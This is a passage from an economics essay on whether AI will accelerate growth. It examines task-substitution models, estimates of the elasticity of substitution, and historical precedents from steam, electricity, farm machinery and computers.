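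R could also rise without anyone changing jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better computer doesn't make people any better at the tasks left to them. Coey questions this, since people often use AI to help with a task instead of handing it over. An electrician might diagnose a fault faster with an AI system and still do the wiring by hand. Once the automated tasks are unlimited, output is proportional to R, so a tool that made people 20 percent more productive at the remaining work would raise GDP by 20 percent. That is about as much as infinitely productive cognitive work would add at σ = 0.3 if nobody changed jobs.

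### Better machines or more automated tasks

These gains happen only once. When machines are so good at a set of tasks that those tasks no longer limit production, improving the machines further at those tasks adds almost nothing. Growth can then continue only if machines take over more tasks or people get better at the ones they keep.

Jones and Tonetti separate these effects in their account of past growth:

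TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's cost share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their own tasks and other sources of productivity. Improvements are yearly rates, measured separately for people and machines on the tasks each performs. If machines do a fixed list of tasks, their share of costs falls as they improve, as design's share did in the two-task economy. Giving machines new tasks keeps their share up.

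In this account, replacing a worker with a machine produces no immediate gain, because a firm switches as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at the task faster than the worker would have. But if AI becomes much cheaper than people at a task before firms start using it, the switch produces an immediate gain.

Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their machines kept improving. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared.

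That percentage depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each sector and estimate how many were automated in each decade. By its estimates, automation rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. From this they inferred that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and most of the evidence that automation drove growth disappears. The argument that the share fades depends only on σ being below 1.

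Output can keep growing indefinitely if machines keep taking over more tasks. If machines do their tasks well enough that those tasks never limit production, and people move freely into the rest, the derivation above implies that output is multiplied by 2^(1/(1−σ)), or 2.7 at σ = 0.3, each time the share of tasks left to people halves. The multiple is the same whether that share falls from 50 percent to 25 or from 4 percent to 2. If the halvings come at regular intervals, output grows at a constant rate, and if the intervals shorten, growth accelerates.

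If the halvings stop, so does this source of growth, though output could be far higher by then. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines never learn to do the last 5 percent of tasks. If the other 95 percent of tasks account for 95 percent of today's costs, making machines infinitely productive at them multiplies output by 3.6 at σ = 0.3 if inputs stay where they are, and by 72 if inputs can move freely to the remaining tasks. Spread over 50 years, that adds 2.6 percent a year to growth without movement and nearly 9 percent with it. Afterwards, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent of tasks, which they set at half a percent a year.

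Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects robots to match people at general labour by about 2030, argues that σ "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do every task, because machines can then build more machines without people. But Bayesian Investor also expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. If energy is essential and its supply grows slowly, σ matters as much as before, because energy replaces labour as the weak link. Energy would probably limit growth less tightly than the number of people does, because machines can build power stations.

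Progress in AI can improve tasks that machines already do or let them take on new ones. When a new model writes the same software faster and more cheaply, the gain fades as software's share of costs shrinks. A longer task horizon can add to the tasks machines do, but only if firms hand those tasks over. The gain is larger if the people who used to do them find work where output is still scarce.

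## How replaceable tasks are: the evidence and the objections

Economists cannot directly observe σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They would need a price and a quantity for each task, such as drafting a contract, and firms rarely record either. A lawyer's salary, for example, pays for dozens of tasks. Firms do record what they spend on wages and equipment, so economists instead estimate how easily capital replaces labour and use the result as a guide to σ.

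### Capital and labour as a stand-in

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, by Albrecht, gives an example in which wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is then 2. If it were 0.3, firms would use only 3 percent more equipment relative to labour, and spending on labour would rise by about 7 percent relative to spending on equipment.

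Nearly all estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that puts the mean at 0.3, a 2021 study by Oberfield and Raval with estimates from 0.5 to 0.7, and a 2025 study by Young with estimates from 0.4 to 0.5. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

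Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper limit on σ. When wages rise, firms can use more of the tasks that machines already do and less of the tasks that people do, to an extent that depends on σ. They can also cut their use of labour further by giving some of the people's tasks to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so σ must be lower.

How much lower is unclear. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and use a formula for how quickly machines' advantage over people shrinks from one task to the next. Together these imply an elasticity between capital and labour of about 1 once firms can reassign tasks, which is higher than any of the estimates they cite. The studies behind those estimates may have mostly captured responses too quick for firms to reassign many tasks. If so, they measured something close to σ itself, and 0.5 is as defensible as 0.3.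 Alternatively, firms may find it harder to reassign tasks than the model assumes, in which case σ is somewhere below the estimates.

Past growth provides another check on σ. With σ below 1, concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks raises labour's productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is the automation rate. If x is 1.7 percent, the gain is 2.4 percent a year when σ is 0.3 and 3.4 percent when σ is 0.5. But by Jones and Tonetti's measure, labour's productivity grew by only 2.3 to 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, depending slightly on σ. If σ were 0.5, people's skill at their tasks and general efficiency would together have had to decline by at least 0.9 percent a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. For the two together not to have declined, σ can be no higher than about 0.26.

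This check relies on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which supply the value of x. If the true rate was half the estimated rate, σ could be as high as 0.65.

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* is the best-known dissent from the low estimates. Raval explains that Piketty's prediction that slower growth will raise capital's share of income holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, the opposite of what we would expect if the elasticity were high. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input.

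Trammell adds that capital's share has stayed roughly constant for centuries, as expected if production needs both capital and labor. That argument is weaker, because an earlier paper by Jones documents substantial trends in capital's share in many countries and industries.

### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti also find that, as computing power became vastly more plentiful, the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If σ is below 1, such a fall is expected, because lower prices then reduce total spending on computing. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Trammell described what he called the pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are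 running out of uses for it that fast.

However, if computers did the same tasks throughout, the fall is much too small for a σ of 0.3. Even if computing became only 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other inputs, which is probably too slow, a σ of 0.3 would have cut computers' share from 4.3 to about 0.7 percent over 25 years. At that rate, the actual fall to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.86.

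Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because each new task that computers took over raised their share. But then the share reflects both new tasks and falling prices, which push it in opposite directions, and nobody can work out σ from it without knowing how many tasks computers took over. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share rises even though production needs every task, because automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the falling price of tasks already automated. So a rising share for AI would not show that σ is above 1, and the falling share for computers does not show that it is 0.3.

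The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. The 4.3 percent came at the peak of an investment boom. Measured from before the boom, the fall is only from 3.7 to 3.0 percent.

AI may already be reversing the trend. Patel pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips were available and total computing power had grown greatly. He thinks smarter models have made an hour of computing more valuable. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, took this as a sign that people had found a new kind of use for computers. Rents could fall again as chipmakers catch up with demand or people run out of new uses.

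### Machines that can do nearly everything

All these estimates come from periods when machines could do only some tasks. Trammell accepts that in the past, adding capital without workers soon stopped raising output much, because a third hammer, as he puts it, is of little use to someone with two hands. But a robot that can do whatever a person can do doesn't need a person to operate it. He argues that once such robots exist, capital will replace labour easily and the old estimates will no longer apply.

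Even highly automated industries depend on people. Trammell said in the interview with Patel that capital receives only about half the value of US computers and electronics, once he counts labour throughout the supply chain. No economist has yet observed a good made without human labour at any stage, including the making of the machines that produce it.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, machines could replace labour completely if they became able to do every task, even if σ were still 0.3. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. So the two camps could agree on σ and still disagree about growth, because they differ on how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

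*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) objects to models in which AI is already a perfect substitute for labour, because this assumption requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. The criticism is fair when such models are applied to the present, but it is weaker as a prediction about future AI because the estimates come from earlier automation.

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 40 years of data, but Coey thinks the last three to five years should fundamentally change people's views, and that some of the model's fixed parameters may shift as AI improves. He suggests adding digital workers that could do the same tasks as people and would grow in number with investment in AI. Mathematically, though, a digital worker is another kind of machine, so it relieves a bottleneck only if it can do the task that is limiting production.

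Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects AI to manage those tasks soon. In his view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for a single task to systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. He thinks the effects were too small to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. He also argues that robots' software is now good enough to learn most physical work, given more data and computing power, so ordinary hardware engineering is the main obstacle.

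Economists who doubt this timetable point to earlier predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. He also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. The economist Ben Jones argues in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)* that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve.

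Radiology is good evidence that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable, but it offers little evidence about AI that could do the rest as well. Self-driving cars are better evidence against McCluskey's dates, since driving is a single task with an obvious market, and automating it still took decades despite ample funding.

### Working around a scarce task

A firm short of people for one task may be able to reorganise so that it needs less of that task. Supermarkets, for example, largely stopped fetching goods for customers by letting customers walk the aisles. McCluskey objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks. Their model allows new methods for each task, which covers a good deal of reorganisation, but it does not allow a firm to drop a task altogether.

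Such changes take time, so capital should replace labour more easily over decades than over a few years. The available technology may also change. Standard models predict that more capital raises wages, but Acemoglu (2025) stresses in *Capital and Wages* that this result assumes accumulating capital does not change which technologies people develop. If a shortage of workers leads inventors to design machines that replace them, studies of short-run responses will understate how replaceable people are.

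Past evidence weakens this objection. Countries differ in capital per worker for decades, long enough for firms to reorganise, yet capital still tends to earn a smaller share of income in the countries with more of it per worker. Inventors have also tried to save labour throughout the period, but labour has remained scarce. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make reorganisation much faster or more thorough than it has been.

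### What people will want to buy

Consumers can also get around a bottleneck by buying things that need little human work. If live tutoring is expensive and tutoring software is nearly free, many families will choose the software. Whether this continues depends on how much people value having a human involved.

A mild preference could be enough to keep people scarce. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, gives an example in which a consumer's well-being is

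u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human service. Machines can provide up to ten units of well-being and people no more than one. Suppose each consumer has one unit of human service and prices reflect the value of the last unit bought. Human service then takes 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. At that point, 10 percent more machine-made goods would raise the value of consumption by only about 0.1 percent.

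Imas has some experimental evidence of such a preference. He and his colleagues had people bid real money for an art print, and the bidders valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but no less for the AI one. Imas believes the bidders valued a connection with the artist. He expects people to value a similar connection in ordinary jobs, so a doctor might leave the paperwork to AI but still explain the diagnosis in person.

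Trammell expects the preference for human service to fade in importance. The US arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 percent. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once horses, yoghurt and yurts were plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. Human service also takes up the customer's time, so a rich person might refuse even a free taxi with a human driver if the driverless one were better, just as few people today would choose to ride a slow, bumpy horse.

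Even if people keep wanting human service, that preference might limit only consumption. In Forethought's version of the model, robots can build more robots without any human labour, so the stock of machines can grow very fast while concerts and conversations stay scarce. McCluskey relies on the same distinction. He allows that people might go on caring for dementia patients, but he doesn't think economic expansion requires that task. A single σ for the whole economy cannot represent this distinction. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that theory alone gives little basis for predicting what would happen to measured GDP.

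### Limits other than labour

If human work were no longer needed, other things would still be scarce. The law can require a person to do a task even when a machine does it better, for example by requiring a licensed person to approve a treatment. Forethought's list of goods that could stay scarce also includes natural resources, patented products and cleared flight paths.

Supply chains would physically limit growth much sooner than heat would. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, caps the world's computing power by assuming that computers can use at most 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That cap is equivalent to more than six quadrillion H100 chips, so heat is a distant limit. But a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, and GATE assumes that the cost of adding computing power rises faster than the square of the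 pace of expansion. About 30 percent of existing capacity also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

### The values that growth models use

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ and GATE uses about 0.6, both within the range of published estimates. If machines become very good at their tasks and people move freely to the rest, each halving of the share of tasks left to people multiplies output by 2.7 when σ is 0.3 and by 5.7 when it is 0.6. GATE assumes that AI can do every task once developers train it with enough computing power, so σ affects the path to full automation more than what comes after.

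We cannot tell from current spending on computing which value of σ is right. GATE chooses σ first, then sets the initial share of automated tasks so that the model matches that spending. A different σ would fit the same spending with a different share.

Better evidence would come from tasks that AI suddenly makes cheap, such as translation. If the price of translation halves relative to other tasks, firms should use 23 percent more of it and spend 38 percent less on it if σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.6, they should use 52 percent more and spend 24 percent less. Researchers would have to follow the same products before and after the price cut, since new uses for cheap translation would make σ look higher than it is. They would also need several years of data, because firms reorganise slowly.

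Direct records of which tasks people and machines do would replace ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate and narrow the range of σ consistent with past growth. Imas proposes asking consumers how much they would pay for a service done entirely by machine, and how much if a person still did one part of it. He told Patel that economists lack basic data on how demand responds to prices, and that the O*NET catalogue of tasks is rarely updated and of very low quality.

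## What steam, electricity, farm machinery and computers did to growth

Steam engines, electric motors, farm machines and computers all took over work that people, animals or older machines had done. They are therefore test cases for whether rapid progress in one technology can lift a whole economy's growth rate. Economic historians have measured several of their effects with growth accounting, in which a technology's contribution depends on both its share of the economy and how fast it improves.

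### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much stationary engines and railways together added to the growth of output per worker.

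| Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year, and more than two thirds of that came from railways.

The calculation for 1870 to 1910 shows why the figures are so small. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so cheaper power saved £37.7 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year. More engines per worker added 0.09 points, and railways added 0.07.

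Steam power improved slowly by modern standards. Between 1800 and 1910, the money cost of a horsepower halved about every 47 years. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so in many places a water wheel remained cheaper. Engineers knew by the early nineteenth century that high pressure would save fuel, but textile mills could not use it economically until the 1840s, when boilers improved. Scientists did not explain why it worked until after 1850. Engines eventually needed only a fifteenth as much coal to do the same work as those built before Watt's. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

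Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. His estimates leave out some indirect benefits. Steamships made trade cheaper, and later engines, which ran more smoothly, may have helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster in cities. These benefits came mostly after 1850, so counting them would raise steam's peak effect on productivity without shortening the delay.

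### Electric motors in American factories

The electric light bulb dates from 1879. In 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The motors' share passed 50 percent by 1919 and approached 80 percent by 1929.

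Productivity gains came late but were then rapid. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

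The gains depended on how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Factory owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, with each section driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the order of work as they were. Later, under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could occupy a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, and could stop one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the extra output from the same capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved.

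Most of the delay occurred because existing factories were still usable. An owner with a serviceable steam-era mill gained little by tearing it down, and adding motors to the old shafting brought only a small part of the benefit. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914, when large power stations and regional networks replaced small generators inside individual plants. In the 1920s, high investment in new factories let many firms design their layouts for electricity from the start.

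Electricity explains only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave firms another reason to reorganise and to keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and higher wages. They find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, but comparing industries cannot separate the effect of electric motors from the effects of other changes in the same factories. Detailed evidence is scarce because, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains, the original records of the manufacturing census were destroyed.

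The effect on the whole economy was smaller. TFP in the private domestic economy rose by about 22 percent over the decade (2 percent a year), compared with 76 percent in manufacturing. David and Wright nevertheless see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. If electrification and the changes that came with it caused much of the increase in growth between 1870–1929 and 1950–1973, they helped shorten the doubling time of income from 40 years to 28, which is a large gain in living standards but far from explosive growth.

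### Farm machinery

Productivity has grown faster in agriculture than in almost any other large part of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, farm TFP grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, while TFP in US private business as a whole grew by 1.2 percent a year up to 2023. At those rates, farms ended the period producing about ten times as much from the same inputs, and private business as a whole about 2.4 times as much.

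People do not eat ten times as much when farms become ten times as productive. As food gets cheaper, they spend a larger share of their money on other things, so the economy as a whole did not grow at 3.3 percent a year as farm productivity did. If farming shrinks from 7 percent of the economy to 1 percent while its TFP keeps growing by 3.3 percent a year, its direct contribution to national TFP growth falls from 0.23 percentage points a year to 0.03. The contribution falls because farming's share of spending shrinks, as design's does in the two-task economy.

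The direct contribution leaves out part of the benefit, because people who left farming produced something else. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who found that better machinery was the main reason labour moved out of agriculture and accounted for a third of the movement into services. Farming therefore fits the weak-link argument, including the extra gain when freed workers move to other tasks.

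The farm data are of little use for measuring delay because they begin in 1950, when many farms already had tractors and machines did a substantial share of the work. The growth also can't all be attributed to machines. Jones and Tonetti's method allows up to 1.5 percentage points a year to come from other sources, which probably include better seeds and fertiliser.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

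Computers are the closest precedent for AI, because they do mental work and have improved exponentially for decades. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices with a person calculating by hand, who takes roughly 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. By the time of the paper, machines had improved on this baseline by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

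Very little of the improvement in computing came before the Second World War. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was about six times as fast as a clerk without one. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. He estimated that the computing power available for a given cost had grown by a factor of between one and five trillion since 1900. If nearly all of that growth came after 1940, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 20 months for 60 years. METR's task horizon has been doubling between four and five times as fast.

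Productivity growth weakened after 1973 and stayed weak for about two decades, while computers were spreading through offices. In a 1987 book review quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as Solow's paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David drew a parallel with electricity, whose effect on productivity had also been hard to find in 1900, and argued that computers too would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them.

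Growth accounting suggests that computers were already adding more than Solow's remark implied. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel split US labour productivity growth outside farming into contributions from information and communications technology (computers, software and telecoms equipment, or ICT) and contributions from everything else. Crafts reproduces their estimates, in percentage points a year.

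| Source of growth | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ICT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| All other productivity gains | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

From 1974 to 1990, information and communications technology (ICT) added 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. This was half of the total and nearly twice what steam added at its peak. Growth was slow because everything else contributed so little. ICT also made up only 1.4 percent of output and 3.3 percent of income, so even very fast improvement could not add much more. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) therefore thinks the real puzzle is why people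 expected more from computers so soon.

### The productivity boom and its end

Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the early and late 1990s. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, ICT's contribution rose by 0.92 points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. About 40 percent of the increase came from the industries that made the equipment. They produced only 2.5 percent of output, but their TFP grew by about 30 percent a year. The rest came from other firms buying much more equipment as its price fell.

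We cannot tell from these figures how fast productivity would have grown without computers. Firms that bought computers may have put off buying other things, and other capital did contribute less in the late 1990s than before 1990. But if computers let firms reorganise in ways that raised output further, the benefit would appear under "all other productivity gains". That line fell slightly during the boom, so there is no sign of a large hidden benefit at the time.

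The boom lasted from about 1995 to 2004. If the extra 0.9 points continued throughout, productivity ended up about 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The economist John Fernald found that productivity growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis. The slowdown was concentrated in the industries that produced information technology or used it intensively, which fits a return to normal growth after an exceptional decade.

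Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, conclude that computing power was not what held productivity back. They extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 and found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth slowed. Chips did change at about the same time as productivity growth. From about 2005 their speed on single tasks improved more slowly, and most further progress came from doing many tasks at once, so programs that could not divide up their work benefited less. Even so, Coyle and Hampton think firms lacked the skills, organisation and other investment needed to use the computing power available.

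Europe's experience supports their view. Reviews cited by Coyle and Hampton agree that ICT played a major role in America's acceleration from 1995 to 2005, but European countries generally gained less, although they could buy much the same machines. The most discouraging part of the record for AI is that an exponential trend in ICT continued for a decade after its visible effect on growth had ended.

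### The productivity J-curve

A more hopeful explanation is that the statistics misrepresent the early years of a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their version the productivity J-curve. To get much from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and develop new products. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later. Statisticians count a new building as part of output, but they count most of this work as a running cost.

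Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million worth of goods a year. It buys a new computer system, and ten employees spend two years solely on reorganising work around it. Output falls to $9 million a year, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the ten employees are developing a better way of running the company, and that work is worth perhaps $1 million a year. If statistics counted this as output, productivity would be unchanged.

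In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new system raises output to $11 million. Measured productivity is now 10 percent higher than at the start. This time the figure is too high, because part of the gain is the return on the $2 million that nobody counted as an investment. If the normal return is 10 percent a year, that part is $200,000 of the extra $1 million. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true path and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

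Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16 percent. But that investment took decades to build up. Even spread over only 20 years, the correction would add less than one percentage point to annual TFP growth.

The J-curve does not explain the earlier delays very well. Steam added little before 1830 because most users had cheaper sources of power, and electric motors added little before 1914 because few factories had the layout to benefit from them. In both cases the gains had yet to occur, so better measurement would not have found them. The J-curve is also hard to apply to the present, because low productivity growth looks the same whether firms are making valuable hidden investments or wasting their money, and only later output will show which.

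### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure the effect of all these technologies at once with their formula, which isolates the growth that comes from machines improving faster than people. To use it, they need to know how many tasks machines took over each year, but no agency collects that information.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens in the car industry, and to estimate the fraction of each task that had been automated. Each task had to exist in 1950 as well as today and be something people could in principle do. They then averaged the fractions, giving every task equal weight. The averages imply an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year for private business as a whole.

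The next steps turn that rate into an estimate of how fast machines improved:

1. Labour's productivity, by their measure, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. With σ at 0.3, concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year.
3. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources of growth.
4. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the remaining 1.3 points must have come from machines. Machines accounted for 35 percent of costs, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

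People hardly improved in seven decades. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. The official data already include additional schooling as a separate input.

The calculation gives a minimum for machines' lead over people, provided that the tasks machines take over require at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If firms have instead tended to automate small, easy tasks first, the true lead could be lower than the calculated minimum.

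The table gives their results by sector. "Lost growth" is the share of TFP growth that would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (for private business and agriculture) or 1987 (for the others). The last column shows how machines' lead changes if the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate.

| Sector | Automation rate, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Lost growth | Lead if automation rate halved |
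|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% | 0.7 |
| Computers | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% | 1.4 |
| Retail | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% | −1.0 |

Using ChatGPT's figures, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector. The result for private business is also the most fragile. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the automation rate changes machines' lead by about 0.4 points, because the method divides the error by 0.7 and then by 0.35. Jones and Tonetti don't estimate the lost growth with the rate halved, but the resulting lead of 0.1 points, on roughly a third of costs, can explain only about 3 percent of TFP growth. Because the lead is a minimum, automation could still have contributed a lot to growth, but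 the method would no longer show it.

The choice of σ matters less. At 0.1, private business loses 57 percent of its TFP growth when automation stops. At 0.5, it loses 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

The headline result has changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. They warned that ChatGPT's estimates were the least reliable part of their results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from the March version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to measure how much its answers vary, but have not yet published margins of error.

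Part of the variation comes from how automation's contribution is defined. By one of Jones and Tonetti's measures, automation contributes nothing, because switching to a machine brings no immediate gain. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is almost all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but almost none if companies like Apple and Google count only in their first year.

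They also report a conflicting result from Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, who inferred automation from industry data instead of asking a language model and found that machines in manufacturing had hardly improved at their tasks since 1960. Jones and Liu assume that people's productivity at each task never changes and leave out all other sources of growth, so their method is not clearly better. But two reasonable methods give different answers about whether machines improved quickly at all, which is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 87 percent. The rate of 1.7 percent a year is still useful as a rough benchmark for the speed of past automation.

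### Whether AI will follow the pattern

The case for expecting a modest effect from AI is strong. Computing power for a given cost doubled about every 20 months for 60 years, but the largest increase in growth that economists can connect with it was about one percentage point, lasting about nine years. Computers also completely took over arithmetic, which offices once employed clerks to do, and now perform it trillions of times faster at almost no cost. Arithmetic stopped being a bottleneck, but the economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

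By Oliner and Sichel's figures, ICT in the late 1990s earned 6.3 percent of income, produced 2.5 percent of output and added 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. To add ten points at the same pace of improvement and investment, AI would have to earn about 35 percent of income and produce 14 percent of output. Faster improvement would reduce the shares required. But if production needs every task, faster improvement would also shrink AI's actual shares unless AI kept taking on new work.

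None of the earlier technologies could keep taking on new mental work of every kind. A steam engine supplied power, and a computer followed instructions that someone had to write for each new use. Their shares of the economy stayed small partly because they could do only a limited range of tasks. Jones argues that AI could be different because machines that can do any cognitive task, and with advanced robots any physical one, would not be held back by a fixed set of tasks that only humans can do. Historical evidence cannot refute this argument, because no such machine has existed.

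Growth has also not always been as steady as it was in the United States. Britain's GDP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4 percent in 1831–1873, according to figures Crafts reports. Steam accounts for only a small part of that increase, and a growing workforce accounts for some of the rest. Still, total factor productivity (TFP) growth rose from zero to 0.75 percent a year during the industrial revolution. The lasting acceleration came from many changes at once, so adding up the contributions of individual machines would have missed most of it.

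Whether the delays are getting shorter depends on which invention counts as the start for computers. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect and electricity about 40. Computers took 24 years from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the start of the boom in 1995. Counting from ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1946, they took 49 years, longer than electricity.

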